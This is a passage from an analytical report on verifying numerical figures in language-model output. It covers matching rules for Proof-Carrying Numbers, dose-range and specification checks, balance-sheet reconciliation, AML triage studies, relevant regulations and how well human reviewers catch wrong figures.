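Checking time grows in proportion to the number of figures and is negligible next to the time a model takes to write them. Data providers can also sign their records cryptographically, which would reveal later changes.

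### What a verified mark allows

These theorems follow almost directly from the definitions, and they are only as strong as the matching rules. With rounding to zero decimals, the true figure of 5.7 becomes 6, so the protocol accepts a model's "6%". But the rule also rounds the displayed number, so a report that the Philippine economy grew by 6.4% would get a verified mark, as would any number from 5.5 up to just below 6.5. A report of 5.4% would get a warning, although 5.4 is closer to the true figure than 6.4 is.

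The conclusion of the paper's soundness proof, that no fabricated value can get a mark, is true only if matching a rule is enough to make a number genuine. A small fix for this case is to round only the value in the record and require v = round(s), so that 6 passes but 6.4 doesn't.

The alias rule has a similar gap. Its formula doesn't require the word "thousand" to appear, so the rule could accept a plain "12" as a match for a spending cap of 12,000.

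Exact matching avoids both problems but can be impractical. In the paper's sample conversation, the database returns 5.69201612823412 and the model writes 5.69%. The program displays a warning because the two numbers don't match exactly, even though few readers would want all 14 decimals.

A sentence can be wrong even when its number matches exactly. Suppose a model writes "Vietnam's economy grew by 5.7%" and tags the number with the claim for the Philippines. The number gets its mark because the values match and the program doesn't compare the rest of the record with the sentence. It would also get one in "the Philippine economy shrank by 5.7%" or "grew by at least 5.7%". A reader who opens the details behind the mark could notice the wrong country.

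Units can go wrong in the same way. The formal claim record includes a unit, but the paper's sample code stores only the country, date, value and indicator, and the tag contains only the digits. If the model writes "million dollars" after an amount in plain dollars, the code won't detect the error.

Current models make such errors. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) put 540 questions about company filings to three agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and checked each number's value separately from its meaning. Of the claims that failed any check, 67.5% to 81.8% passed on value but failed on meaning. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that an investment group held 256 shares of a company, but the 256 in the filing was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 reported $542 as $0.54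 million.

The percentages don't show how many wrong numbers Proof-Carrying Numbers would have marked as verified, because they include cases of correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs and because the value check deliberately ignored errors of scale.

The protocol also doesn't cover calculated figures yet. The child's maximum of 2.1 mg would stay unmarked, because the database contains only the 0.15. In a pipeline, a missing mark offers little protection. A person may notice it, but an action stage that receives plain digits will use them, and earlier stages may have calculated with a wrong figure before the display check runs.

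Solatorio reports no measurements from a deployment, and mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers with "reasonable recall" but gives no rates. The nearest available figure is SymGen's 99.5%, which measures how often placeholders named the right field, not how many numbers had one. So nobody knows how many figures in a typical answer would remain untagged, or whether readers would treat the untagged ones with more caution.

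### A matching rule for limits

A rounding rule that suits growth rates can be dangerous for a maximum dose. If 0.15 mg/kg rounds to 0.2, the published rule, applied at one decimal place, accepts any value up to just below 0.25. A displayed limit of 0.24 mg/kg would be marked as verified and would allow the 14 kg child 3.36 mg instead of 2.1 mg.

A rule for limits should round only in the safe direction. With k decimals, the displayed limit v would have to satisfy

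maximum: v = ⌊10ᵏ × s⌋ / 10ᵏ

minimum: v = ⌈10ᵏ × s⌉ / 10ᵏ

The first formula always rounds down and the second always rounds up. For a child of 13.7 kg, the exact maximum is 0.15 × 13.7 = 2.055 mg. Ordinary rounding to one decimal gives 2.1 mg, which exceeds the maximum, while the first formula gives 2.0 mg. Rounding in a fixed direction also solves the problem of repeated rounding. Rounding 2.449 down to two decimals and then to one gives 2.44 and then 2.4, the same as rounding it down to one decimal at once.

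The stored limit should keep all its digits, because rounding down too far can leave a patient undertreated. Software should round only the final result, to the precision of the syringe or the payment system.

The comparator, such as "no more than" or "at least", has to match too. It should be a value in a field that software writes out, as in claim-locked reporting. If the model writes the phrase, the program has to read it back from the text and compare it with the record, which can introduce new errors.

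The software should compare two figures only if their units measure the same thing. It can convert 150 micrograms per kg to 0.15 mg/kg exactly. It should reject comparisons of mg/kg per dose with mg/kg per day, and of mg/kg with mg when the patient's weight is missing. The condition "under 50 kg" needs its own field, and the software should check it against the patient's record before applying the limit.

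If any of these comparisons fails or is impossible, the action should stop. Showing the number without a mark is reasonable when someone is reading economic statistics, but not when a program is about to enter a dose. Stopping would cause more interruptions, sometimes over correct numbers, as when FinVerify rejected correct answers or left them undecided. No experiment has tested this combination of rules, though VeriFin and FinVerify already check units and periods.

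### What each method can catch

The table assumes that the stored source figures are correct. "Limit rule" means the rule just described, and "PCN" means Proof-Carrying Numbers with exact matching. A second model could catch any of these errors but catches none reliably, so the table leaves it out. Of these methods, only a schema with required fields detects an omitted limit. The separate list of constraints that a small model kept during compaction also addresses omitted limits.

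| Alteration | Code | Placeholders | Schema | PCN | VeriFin | Limit rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong digit in a copied figure | no | yes | only after storage | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong arithmetic | yes | if software calculates | no | leaves it unmarked | yes | if software calculates |
| Unannounced rounding | no | yes | only after storage | yes | yes | if it loosens the limit |
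| Wrong unit or scale | no | if the field includes it | if the field is required | not in the sample code | yes | yes |
| Misattribution | no | no | no | no | yes | if it checks what the limit applies to |
| Reversed or softened limit | no | no | if a field stores the direction | no | no | yes |
| Dropped condition | no | no | if the field is required | no | no | yes |
| Invention | no | only inside placeholders | no | leaves it unmarked | yes | yes |
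| Omission | no | no | if the field is required | no | no | no |

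## Numerical checks in medicine, drug manufacturing and finance

Hospitals, drug manufacturers and banks checked for wrong figures long before they had language models. Their software searches for impossible values, totals that don't add up and unexplained changes to records, and staff sign off on the results. These checks work well against a misplaced decimal point but much less well against a plausible number with the wrong label, which is a common error in text written by models.

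### Clinical notes in new words

A wrong figure in a patient's record can lead directly to the wrong treatment. If a note records a potassium level of 6.2 mmol/L as 4.2, a level that needs urgent attention looks normal.

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used small open models to rewrite 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a large database of hospital records. The models were Llama, Mistral and Qwen versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they received either a whole note or chunks of about 150 words. The prompt asked for "a diverse paraphrase" in high-quality English and didn't tell them to keep numbers exact.

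The researchers then checked the facts in 25 notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro split the notes into single claims, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the other version of the note supported each claim. Precision is the same measure as support, and recall the same as survival, but counted for claims instead of numbers. The table gives the results for the five notes longer than 2,000 words. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share without support.

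| Model and input | Claims per note | Precision | Recall | Unsupported claims per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, whole note | 101 | 90.4% | 30.9% | about 10 |
| Llama, chunks | 297 | 86.8% | 79.4% | about 39 |
| Mistral, whole note | 186 | 95.9% | 71.9% | about 8 |
| Mistral, chunks | 251 | 93.8% | 77.9% | about 16 |

Llama preserved far more of the original when it worked in chunks. Precision fell by less than four points, but the number of unsupported claims in a note roughly quadrupled, partly because a model often couldn't see context that appeared in another chunk. The test used only five notes and an AI judge, so the comparison isn't precise, though the gain in Llama's recall is very large.

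A larger test by Liu and colleagues supports this. They trained software to assign diagnosis codes, a task that requires attention to detail because there are about 8,000 codes. The software's F1 score was 0.56 with the original notes, 0.45 to 0.52 with notes rewritten whole, and 0.52 to 0.55 with notes rewritten in chunks. The score fell further, gradually, over five successive rewrites. Predictions of which patients would return to hospital within 30 days hardly changed, so a developer who tested only those predictions would have concluded that the rewritten notes were fine.

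None of these scores separates numbers from other facts. But one of the researchers also examined individual false claims, and several involved figures:

| Claim in the rewritten note | What the researcher found | Would a range check catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| respiration rate of 142 a minute | 142 is a blood pressure | yes, nobody breathes that fast |
| blood pressure of 18/97 | 18 is the respiration rate and 96 the oxygen saturation | yes, the first value should be the higher one |
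| blood pressure of 168/45 at discharge | the reading comes from the emergency department | no |
| most recent pulse of 95 | a later reading exists | no |
| 1–2 alcoholic drinks a day | the database has "4-20" in privacy brackets | no |

In the last example, the model probably filled a blank with a normal-looking number rather than miscopying one. MIMIC's brackets mark text that software replaced to protect patients' privacy, and the researchers converted these placeholders to underscores before the model rewrote the text. The other four examples are misattributions, one of which also changes 96 to 97. These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, and larger models may well make fewer such mistakes.

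### Dose-range checks

Prescribing software often compares a dose with a permitted range. For a drug dosed by weight, a dose d passes if

L × w ≤ d ≤ U × w

where w is the patient's weight and L and U are the lowest and highest permitted doses per kilogram. In the earlier invented example, U is 0.15 mg/kg, so the 14 kg child may receive up to 2.1 mg. Suppose the doctor wants the starting dose of 0.05 mg/kg, or 0.7 mg, every six hours:

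| Error | What the software receives | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decimal point one place too far right | 7 mg | blocked |
| Decimal point one place too far left | 0.07 mg | passes unless the range has a lower end |
| Maximum used as starting dose | 2.1 mg | passes |
| Wrong interval | 0.7 mg every three hours | passes |
| Weight in pounds entered as kilograms | 1.5 mg for a child of "31 kg" | passes |

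The wrong interval would even pass a check of the daily total, because eight doses of 0.7 mg make 5.6 mg and the sheet allows 8.4 mg (four doses of 2.1 mg). Only a separate check of the time between doses would catch the error.

The software also uses the wrong weight to calculate the limit. With a weight of 31 kg, the limit rises from 2.1 mg to about 4.6 mg. A pipeline that calculated the maximum dose from the same weight would also get about 4.6 mg, and the check would approve it. Comparing the weight with the child's age or an earlier measurement could reveal the error.

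A narrower range would catch more errors, but it would also stop more correct prescriptions, and staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss them. A range check is best at catching errors of scale. It can't detect a permitted dose that differs from the one the doctor intended, so software should also compare the dose with the original order.

The dose range should come from a maintained drug database, not from a handoff between model calls, which may have altered it. Ordinary code should compare the dose with the range, because the models that Kousar and colleagues tested approved some forbidden doses even when given the rules.

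### Specification limits and audit trails

A drug manufacturer can release a batch only if its test results meet the specification, the approved set of limits for that product. A wrong figure can lead the manufacturer to release a weak or contaminated batch to patients, or to destroy a good one.

Suppose a tablet must contain 95.0% to 105.0% of the amount on its label, and the laboratory measures 94.949%. The rule in the United States Pharmacopeia, the official collection of US drug standards, is to round the final result to as many decimals as the limit has before comparing it with the limit. The result rounds to 94.9%, and the batch fails. But if one stage of a pipeline reports 94.95% and the next rounds that to 95.0%, the batch passes.

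This convention is more lenient than comparing the unrounded value, which was recommended earlier for limits in general. A result of 94.96% passes under the Pharmacopeia's rule, although it is below 95. The rounding is effectively part of the limit, so a gate for laboratory results has to apply it, but only once and to the unrounded result.

Regulators expect manufacturing records to be attributable to a person, legible, made at the time of the work, original and accurate. US regulations require manufacturers to check the inputs and outputs of their computer systems for accuracy, as often and as thoroughly as the system's complexity and reliability warrant. In the EU, Annex 11 of the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), which covers computer systems, calls for a second person or validated software to check critical data entered by hand. Under the annex, manufacturers should also consider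 keeping an audit trail, a log of each change or deletion of relevant data and the reason for it.

An audit trail can show that someone changed 94.949% to 95.1% in a laboratory's database. It won't show that a model read 94.949% and wrote 95.0% in a summary, because the record hasn't changed. Someone has to compare the summary with the record to find that error, or the software can prevent it by inserting the stored result through a placeholder.

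The EU last made major changes to Annex 11 in 2011, according to European Pharmaceutical Review, and didn't write it with machine learning in mind. The European Commission has closed its *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which covered a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on AI. In his Pharmaceutical Online column *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari reports that the Annex 22 draft drew about 1,300 comments. It was still a draft on November 4, 2026, and the European Medicines Agency had expected a final text by the end of the year.

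The draft says that large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This would presumably exclude a pipeline in which a language model decides whether 94.949% meets the specification. For less critical work, the draft permits language models if qualified people check that the output is suitable.

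The exclusion may be dropped. GMP Publishing reports that many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology. The agency held a workshop on the subject in the summer of 2026 and, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, was reassessing the exclusion.

### A balance sheet that adds up

In finance, a wrong figure can mislead investors, hide a broken loan condition or make a bank look safer than it is. Accountants can check for such errors because many of their figures must agree with each other. Total assets, for example, must equal both the sum of the individual assets and liabilities plus equity.

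Here is an invented company's balance sheet in millions of dollars, with three different errors:

| | Correct | Wrong digit | Two items swapped | Wrong scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 800 |
| Unpaid customer bills | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| Equipment | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
| Total assets | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5,000 |
| Liabilities | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3,000 |
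| Equity | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Do the assets add up to the total? | yes | no, they make 6.0 | yes | yes |
| Do liabilities and equity equal assets? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Checking the sums reveals the wrong digit but neither of the other errors. If the company's lender requires it to hold at least $1 million in cash, swapping the two items hides that the company has not met this requirement.

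The wrong scale could come from a stage that reads "in thousands" as "in millions". If a + b = c, then ka + kb = kc for any number k, so the software can't detect an error that multiplies every figure by the same factor, however many sums of this kind it checks.

To catch the error, the software needs a figure that wasn't affected by it. Suppose the company earned $500,000 and has a million shares, so it reports earnings of $0.50 per share. If the profit becomes $500 million, the same division gives $500 per share, which clearly doesn't match the reported figure. But if the share count is under the same heading, it also grows a thousandfold, and the result is $0.50 again. Last year's balance sheet is a better comparison, because hardly any company grows a thousandfold in a year.

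XBRL, the format that VeriFin reads, lets software run such checks automatically, because a filing also states which figures should add up to which totals. A validator that recalculates those totals has to allow for rounding. For example, three amounts of $1.4 million each appear as 1 in a table of whole millions, while their total of $4.2 million appears as 4. With n items, rounding alone can cause a difference of up to (n + 1)/2 units, so a validator can miss small errors in long sums.

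In the human-readable version of XBRL, each figure's label includes a scale, which tells software to treat a printed 5.0 as 5,000,000. If the company chooses the wrong scale for the whole table, every total still passes its check. A stage that copies only the printed 5.0 into a handoff loses the scale. XBRL checks also don't help with amounts that exist only in prose. In Li and Liu's tests, models trained on financial text invented revenue figures of this kind.

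### Figures in money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Suppose a customer makes nine cash deposits of $9,500 in a week, each just below a $10,000 reporting threshold. A summary that lists only "deposits of $85,500" gives the correct total but omits the number and size of the deposits, which made them suspicious.

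In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) tested a system that helps with these decisions. It retrieves bank policies, customer details, transactions and similar past cases, each with an identifier. A model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert and must cite evidence for its reasons. A program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts, dates and thresholds match them. If any check fails, the program sends the errors back to the model for a new version.

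The full system adds counterfactual checks, which change or remove a piece of evidence and run the model again. If the model's stated deciding factor is a link to a risky business partner, removing that link should change the recommendation or at least the explanation.

| System | Numerical inconsistency | Invented policy | Citations that exist | Escalation score (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
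| Model alone | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| With retrieval | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| With retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

Numerical inconsistency covers wrong amounts, totals, thresholds and orders of events. It fell by almost half with retrieval, and the remaining inconsistency fell by half with the counterfactual checks. This looks like good evidence for checking figures against retrieved sources, though the study leaves a lot unclear.

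The paper says that the program that checks citations and amounts ran in every system based on a language model. If so, it is odd that 38% of the citations from the model alone didn't exist, since the program was supposed to reject such citations. If the program ran in only some of the systems, it may explain much of the improvement. The drop from 0.06 to 0.03 therefore can't confidently be credited to the counterfactual checks. It also isn't obvious why removing evidence and running the model again would correct an amount.

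Torres and colleagues don't name the models or say whether the 0.03 is a share of alerts, sentences or figures. The transactions were synthetic, because banks can't publish real ones. The direction of the result seems plausible, but I wouldn't assume the numbers hold outside this test.

### Traceability without an error rate

The official texts on these sectors ask for accuracy, records and testing. None of those below states what share of figures may be wrong.

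| Text | Status | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | law, with a proposed delay | appropriate accuracy in high-risk systems, with the measures stated in the instructions |
| US drug manufacturing regulations | binding | accuracy checks on computer inputs and outputs |
| EU Annex 11 | guidance that inspectors use | extra checks of critical data entered by hand, and audit trails |
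| EU Annex 22 | draft on November 4, 2026 | no language models in critical uses |
| FDA guidance on AI in regulatory decisions | issued as a draft in January 2025 | evidence that a model is credible for a particular use |
| Basel principles on risk data (BCBS 239) | international standard from 2013 | reconciliation of reports with their sources, and validation rules |
| US model-risk guidance | guidance from April 2026 | sound testing and monitoring, but not of generative AI |
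| OCC framework | guidance for examiners from November 2026 | controls in proportion to the harm an AI system could do |

The AI Act's article covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices and software that rates people's creditworthiness. A tool that only rewrites clinical notes may fall outside it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026 or, for AI in products such as medical devices, August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing both dates.

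The FDA's draft guidance covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The agency asks companies to consider how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. By that reasoning, a model that extracts a maximum dose needs stronger evidence than one that extracts the size of a trial.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, wrote its principles mainly for the largest banks, and national supervisors apply them. The Committee compares the accuracy it requires to materiality in accounting, where an error matters if it could change someone's decision. This suits limits better than a fixed percentage would, because when a bank's capital is just above its minimum, a 1% error could change whether the bank appears to meet it.

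The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly. It also excludes simple arithmetic such as spreadsheet calculations. If a language model extracts loan amounts from contracts and a spreadsheet adds them up, the guidance covers neither step. It does cover a conventional credit model that uses the total, and it lists the quality of inputs among the factors that make a model risky. Under the guidance, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything excluded. Banks face no supervisory criticism simply for not following the guidance, but they can for unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

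The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On November 4, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed with a framework for examiners that does cover these systems. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.)

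In its framework, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying AI systems by the consequences of failure rather than by how advanced they are. A simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. In a pipeline, the stage that acts on a limit therefore needs stronger controls than the one that describes it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. It also notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

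A clause in the Annex 22 draft is the closest thing to an error rate. It requires an AI model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer therefore first has to measure how often its staff get things wrong, which many companies probably don't know.

Traceability is easier to require than accuracy because an inspector can see whether a number has a link to its source. But the link can lead to the right value while the sentence around the number gives the wrong patient, period or direction, as can also happen with Proof-Carrying Numbers.

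### Whether reviewers catch wrong figures

Many of these rules rely on a person to review a model's output. The OCC framework distinguishes between people who approve an output before anyone uses it and people who watch a system and can intervene. A person who is only watching may intervene too late to stop a payment or an injection.

Evidence that reviewers catch wrong figures is mixed at best. In the studies described earlier, specialists misjudged about four in ten hidden test claims, and seeing each number's source didn't help readers find planted errors. Annotators who only had to trace numbers to an agent's files nearly always agreed with each other, so giving reviewers a narrow task and the relevant material may help.

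Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can miss some errors. Bhandari describes a pharmaceutical company whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. A later review of several months of ratings found that the tool had never rated a problem at one site as high-risk, although some should have been. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products and looked for words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging.

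These were ratings, not measurements, and the story comes from a consultant who sells compliance advice. But a stage that always rounds a maximum up could cause the same problem. Each figure would look acceptable alone, but a count would reveal the pattern. For example, if 10% of problems at similar sites are high-risk, the chance of seeing none in 40 is about 1.5%.

Adding a second reviewer can help as little as adding a second identical gate. If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong figures and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 16%. But both will miss an error that can be found only in a source neither of them sees.

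Under the Annex 22 draft, when a manufacturer relies on a human reviewer and therefore tests the model less, the reviewer's performance should be "monitored like any other manual process". One way to do this is to plant known errors in copies of real reports. If a reviewer catches 36 of 40, the true detection rate is probably between 77% and 96%, so even a fairly large test leaves a lot of uncertainty. The planted errors should include swapped labels, missing conditions and omitted limits, because a reviewer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss those.
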